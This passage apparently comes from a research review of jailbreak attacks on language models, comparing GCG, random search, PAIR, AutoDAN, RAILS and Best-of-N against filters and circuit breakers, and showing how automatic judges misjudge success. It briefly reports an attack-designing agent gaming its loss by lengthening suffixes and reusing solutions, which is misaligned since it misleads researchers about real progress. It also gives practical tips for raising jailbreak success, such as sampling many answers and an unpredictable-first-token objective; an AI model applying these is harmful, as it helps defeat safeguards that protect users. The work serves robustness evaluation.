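The best and worst attacks both work without gradients, so being gradient-free is a poor guide to an attack's strength. Random search in a template had the highest success rate for a given amount of computation, but it had two advantages over GCG. It used a handwritten template, and the study didn't count the effort of writing it. A judge could also check up to ten of its suffixes per request. Even without a template, GCG beat the other three gradient-free attacks on average.

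Several of these rates are far below those in the attacks' original papers. PAIR succeeded on 19% of requests to Vicuna-13B here, compared with 88% originally, and AutoDAN on 1% of requests to Llama 2, compared with 65.6%. The system prompt probably explains much of AutoDAN's drop, since Liu and colleagues found that a strong system prompt defeated the attack. The settings also differed. PAIR had 60 queries per request here instead of 90, and AutoDAN ran for up to 100 rounds of 64 prompts each, which gives the 6,400 evaluations in the first table.

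The filter results show why success at a fixed budget can mislead. The filter scores text by how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs in a collection of a trillion tokens, which makes it very cheap to run. Without adaptation, random search never got past it. Boreiko and colleagues then compared this filter with one that uses Llama 2's own probabilities, in a test with 50 requests:

| Filter on Llama 2 | Success of adapted random search | Median operations |
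|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 3.4 × 10¹⁶ |
| Token-pair counts | 62% | 5.2 × 10¹⁶ |
| Llama 2's own probabilities | 62% | 2.3 × 10¹⁷ |

The two filters stopped the same share of attacks, but the second made the attacker do about 4.5 times as much computation. A test with a small compute budget would have rated the second filter as safer. Boreiko and colleagues call this a false sense of robustness. That seems too strong when the attacker has a small budget, but it is a fair warning about published tests, which often use much less computation than a determined attacker could.

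### More searching or more answers

GCG normally uses less than 0.01% of its computation to produce an answer. Beyer and colleagues tested whether an attacker would do better to search less and sample more answers from each prompt. They ran GCG on 100 requests and counted a request as a success if any answer scored above 0.5 for harm. The first row of the table uses their figure of 92 answers per GCG step to estimate the computation needed for each combination of steps and answers.

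| Target | 5 steps, 1 answer | 5 steps, 50 answers | 250 steps, 1 answer | 250 steps, 50 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Approximate cost, in answers* | *460* | *510* | *23,000* | *23,050* |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22% | 46% | 37% | 79% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 11% | 44% | 20% | 87% |
| Llama 2 7B, trained to refuse even after a compliant opening | 0% | 4% | 4% | 52% |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 1% | 7% | 2% | 11% |

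On Llama 3.1, sending each plain request 50 times succeeded on 46% of requests. This was a higher success rate than 250 steps of GCG followed by one answer, and it took about 1/460 of the computation. On the specially trained Llama 2, extra answers helped much less without a search, and GCG needed both 250 steps and 50 answers to succeed about half the time. Across the attacks they tested, Beyer and colleagues found that better use of sampling raised success by up to 37 percentage points for the same computation, or cut computation by a factor of up to 100 for the same success.

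The number of answers per request can also change which model looks safer. Gemma resisted GCG better than Llama 3.1 with one answer but worse with 50.

Beyer and colleagues then checked whether the prompts improved during each attack by sampling the same number of answers at every step. Only GCG's prompts improved consistently, though PAIR's improved to a lesser extent. The other attacks, including AutoDAN and BEAST, seem to succeed largely because of their starting prompts and repeated tries. GCG's search mainly made refusals less frequent. When the model complied, its answers were about as harmful late in the search as early on.

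These results favour GCG as a search method, but they don't show that its gradient is the reason, because neither this study nor Boreiko and colleagues' compared GCG with a version that picks its candidates at random. The closest test is the equal-budget one on Llama 2, where GCG and the core version of RAILS nearly tied.

The choice of objective also affected the success rate. Instead of optimizing for a target prefix, Beyer and colleagues tried making the model's first token as unpredictable as possible, which requires no target text. After five steps and 50 answers, this version succeeded on 64% of requests to Llama 3.1, compared with 46% for the usual objective. It did slightly worse than the usual objective on the circuit-broken model.

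### What stronger gradient attacks can do

GCG is a weak baseline because it is an old attack with default settings that nobody has tuned for each new target. *Claudini* gives a better idea of what an attacker with the weights can do. It tested the agents' attack algorithms on targets the agents hadn't seen.

In one experiment, the agents worked only on making three small models write random tokens. The researchers then used the resulting algorithms for prompt injection against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a much larger model trained to resist such attacks. The best algorithms made the model print a chosen word in all 50 tests, while the best older method, after automatic tuning, succeeded in 82%. On an 8-billion-parameter version, the best agent-designed algorithm succeeded in 92% of tests.

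In this test, the researchers fed the attacks to the model as tokens. Some of the strings may split into different tokens when an attacker sends them as text, as happened in Chen and colleagues' tests. The 100% success rate therefore applies to an attacker who can feed tokens to the model directly.

Tuning alone also lowered GCG's average loss across five models on the random-token task from 4.43 to 3.26. The best agent-designed algorithms reached 1.85. On Llama 2, however, tuned GCG had a loss of 3.05, lower than the 4.17 and 4.49 of the two best agent-designed algorithms overall. RAILS ranked too low to be among the 25 methods that the researchers tuned, so tuning might lower its high loss too.

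The agents mostly combined and adjusted published ideas, and the researchers saw no fundamentally new ones. Late in one run, an agent began to cheat by lengthening the suffix and reusing earlier solutions, which lowered the loss on the request it was working on but didn't help on new ones. Each run used five data-centre GPUs and an ordinary coding agent subscription costing at most $200 a month. The researchers have released the algorithms, so later attackers can use them without paying to repeat the runs.

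The agent-designed attacks don't help someone who can't compute a gradient, except by producing suffixes on a surrogate model.

### How judges get it wrong

Most of these success rates depend on an automatic judge. Boreiko and colleagues measured how often judges disagree with people by labelling 2,000 answers by hand, without knowing which attack or model had produced them. These are three of the judges they checked:

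| Judge | Agreement with people | Harmless answers it marked as harmful | Harmful answers it missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, trained for *HarmBench* | 92% | 4% | 18% |
| Llama 3 70B, with instructions from another benchmark | 84% | 3% | 42% |
| Llama 3 70B, with the researchers' own instructions | 91% | 10% | 6% |

The last two judges are the same model with different instructions, and one misses seven times as many harmful answers as the other.

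A judge's false alarms accumulate when an attack gets many tries. If the judge wrongly accepts a harmless answer with probability $\varepsilon$, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false success in $n$ answers is $1-(1-\varepsilon)^n$, the same formula as for Best-of-N. At 4%, 20 harmless answers produce at least one false success 56% of the time. Judges probably make fewer mistakes on plain refusals than on the mixed answers that Boreiko and colleagues labelled, but even at 0.1%, 512 answers produce a false success 40% of the time, and at 0.01%, 10,000 answers do so 63% of the time.

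Missed harmful answers also favour attacks with many tries. A judge that misses 18% of harmful answers would lower a single-answer attack's measured success rate from 50% to 41%, but it would almost certainly catch at least one of ten harmful answers to the same request.

The judge's accuracy can also change from one attack to another. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges don't measure robustness reliably when the attack, the target model or the set of requests changes. It cites earlier work in which strange suffixes confused judges, judges gave too much weight to style, and models wrote answers that sounded harmful but were deliberately wrong. A judge that works well on ordinary answers may therefore fail on those an attack produces, especially if the attack has trained on that judge's scores.

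### The 2026 human study

*All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* includes a human check of IHO and two other attacks, with 128 tries per request. One of the researchers labelled a random sample of answers that the automatic judge had scored above 0.8, without knowing which attack or defence was used. The judge overstated success by up to 213% relative to the corrected rate, enough to make a true rate of 15% appear as 47%.

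To correct the rates, the researchers estimated $q$, the share of the judge's positive verdicts that the human labels confirmed. They counted a request with $k$ positive verdicts as $1-(1-q)^k$ of a success, then averaged over all requests.

If people confirm 30% of the positive verdicts, a request with one positive verdict counts as 0.30 of a success, and a request with ten counts as 0.97. The correction therefore lowers the success rate most when an attack rarely gets a positive verdict, and it was largest on the circuit-broken model.

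The corrected rates may still be too high. The formula treats the judge's mistakes as independent, but a judge that wrongly counts one answer to a request as harmful may make the same mistake on ten similar ones. Also, only one person did the check, and they didn't look for harmful answers that the judge had missed.

### Which comparisons hold up

After the correction, IHO was still clearly ahead of untrained inpainting and still had a high success rate against GLM-5.3-Flash. It probably also beats GCG on circuit breakers. Even if IHO's 62% success rate there were overstated as much as the most overstated result, about 20% would remain, or 12 of the 60 requests, while GCG had no successes.

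The near-tie between GCG and the core version of RAILS should also hold. Both attacks produced the same kind of suffix and submitted one per request, so a judge's mistakes would probably affect them about equally. Full RAILS is more exposed to such mistakes because it submits up to 20 suffixes, but the version that submitted only one did almost as well.

Random search in a template led GCG by 61 percentage points in Boreiko and colleagues' tests, which is probably too large a lead for judging errors to explain entirely. If the judge wrongly counted 4% of harmless answers as successes and checked ten answers per request, its errors alone would produce a success rate of about 34%, far below the reported 89%. A template that imposes a fixed structure might cause more errors than that, as it did when GPT-4, acting as judge, gave full marks to empty outlines from Claude 2.1.

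Some results don't need a judge to decide whether an answer is harmful. In the prompt injection study where random candidates did at least as well as gradient-chosen ones, a program checked what the agent had done. *Claudini*'s tests check for a particular word or a "safe" verdict from a classifier. Fooling that classifier is only part of a jailbreak, because the attacker still has to get a harmful answer from the model behind it.

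Beyer and colleagues' results are most reliable when the number of answers stays the same, because each extra answer gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. On the specially trained Llama 2, going from five steps to 250 raised success from 4% to 52%. Both tests used 50 answers, so extra chances for mistakes can't explain that gain, though they could explain part of the gain from one answer to 50.

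Small differences in success rate between attacks are much less reliable, as are perfect scores that depend on a low threshold for judging a response harmful. People also need to check the success rates of Best-of-N after thousands of tries, because the attack needs only one success per request, so a single false positive can make a failed attack count as a success.
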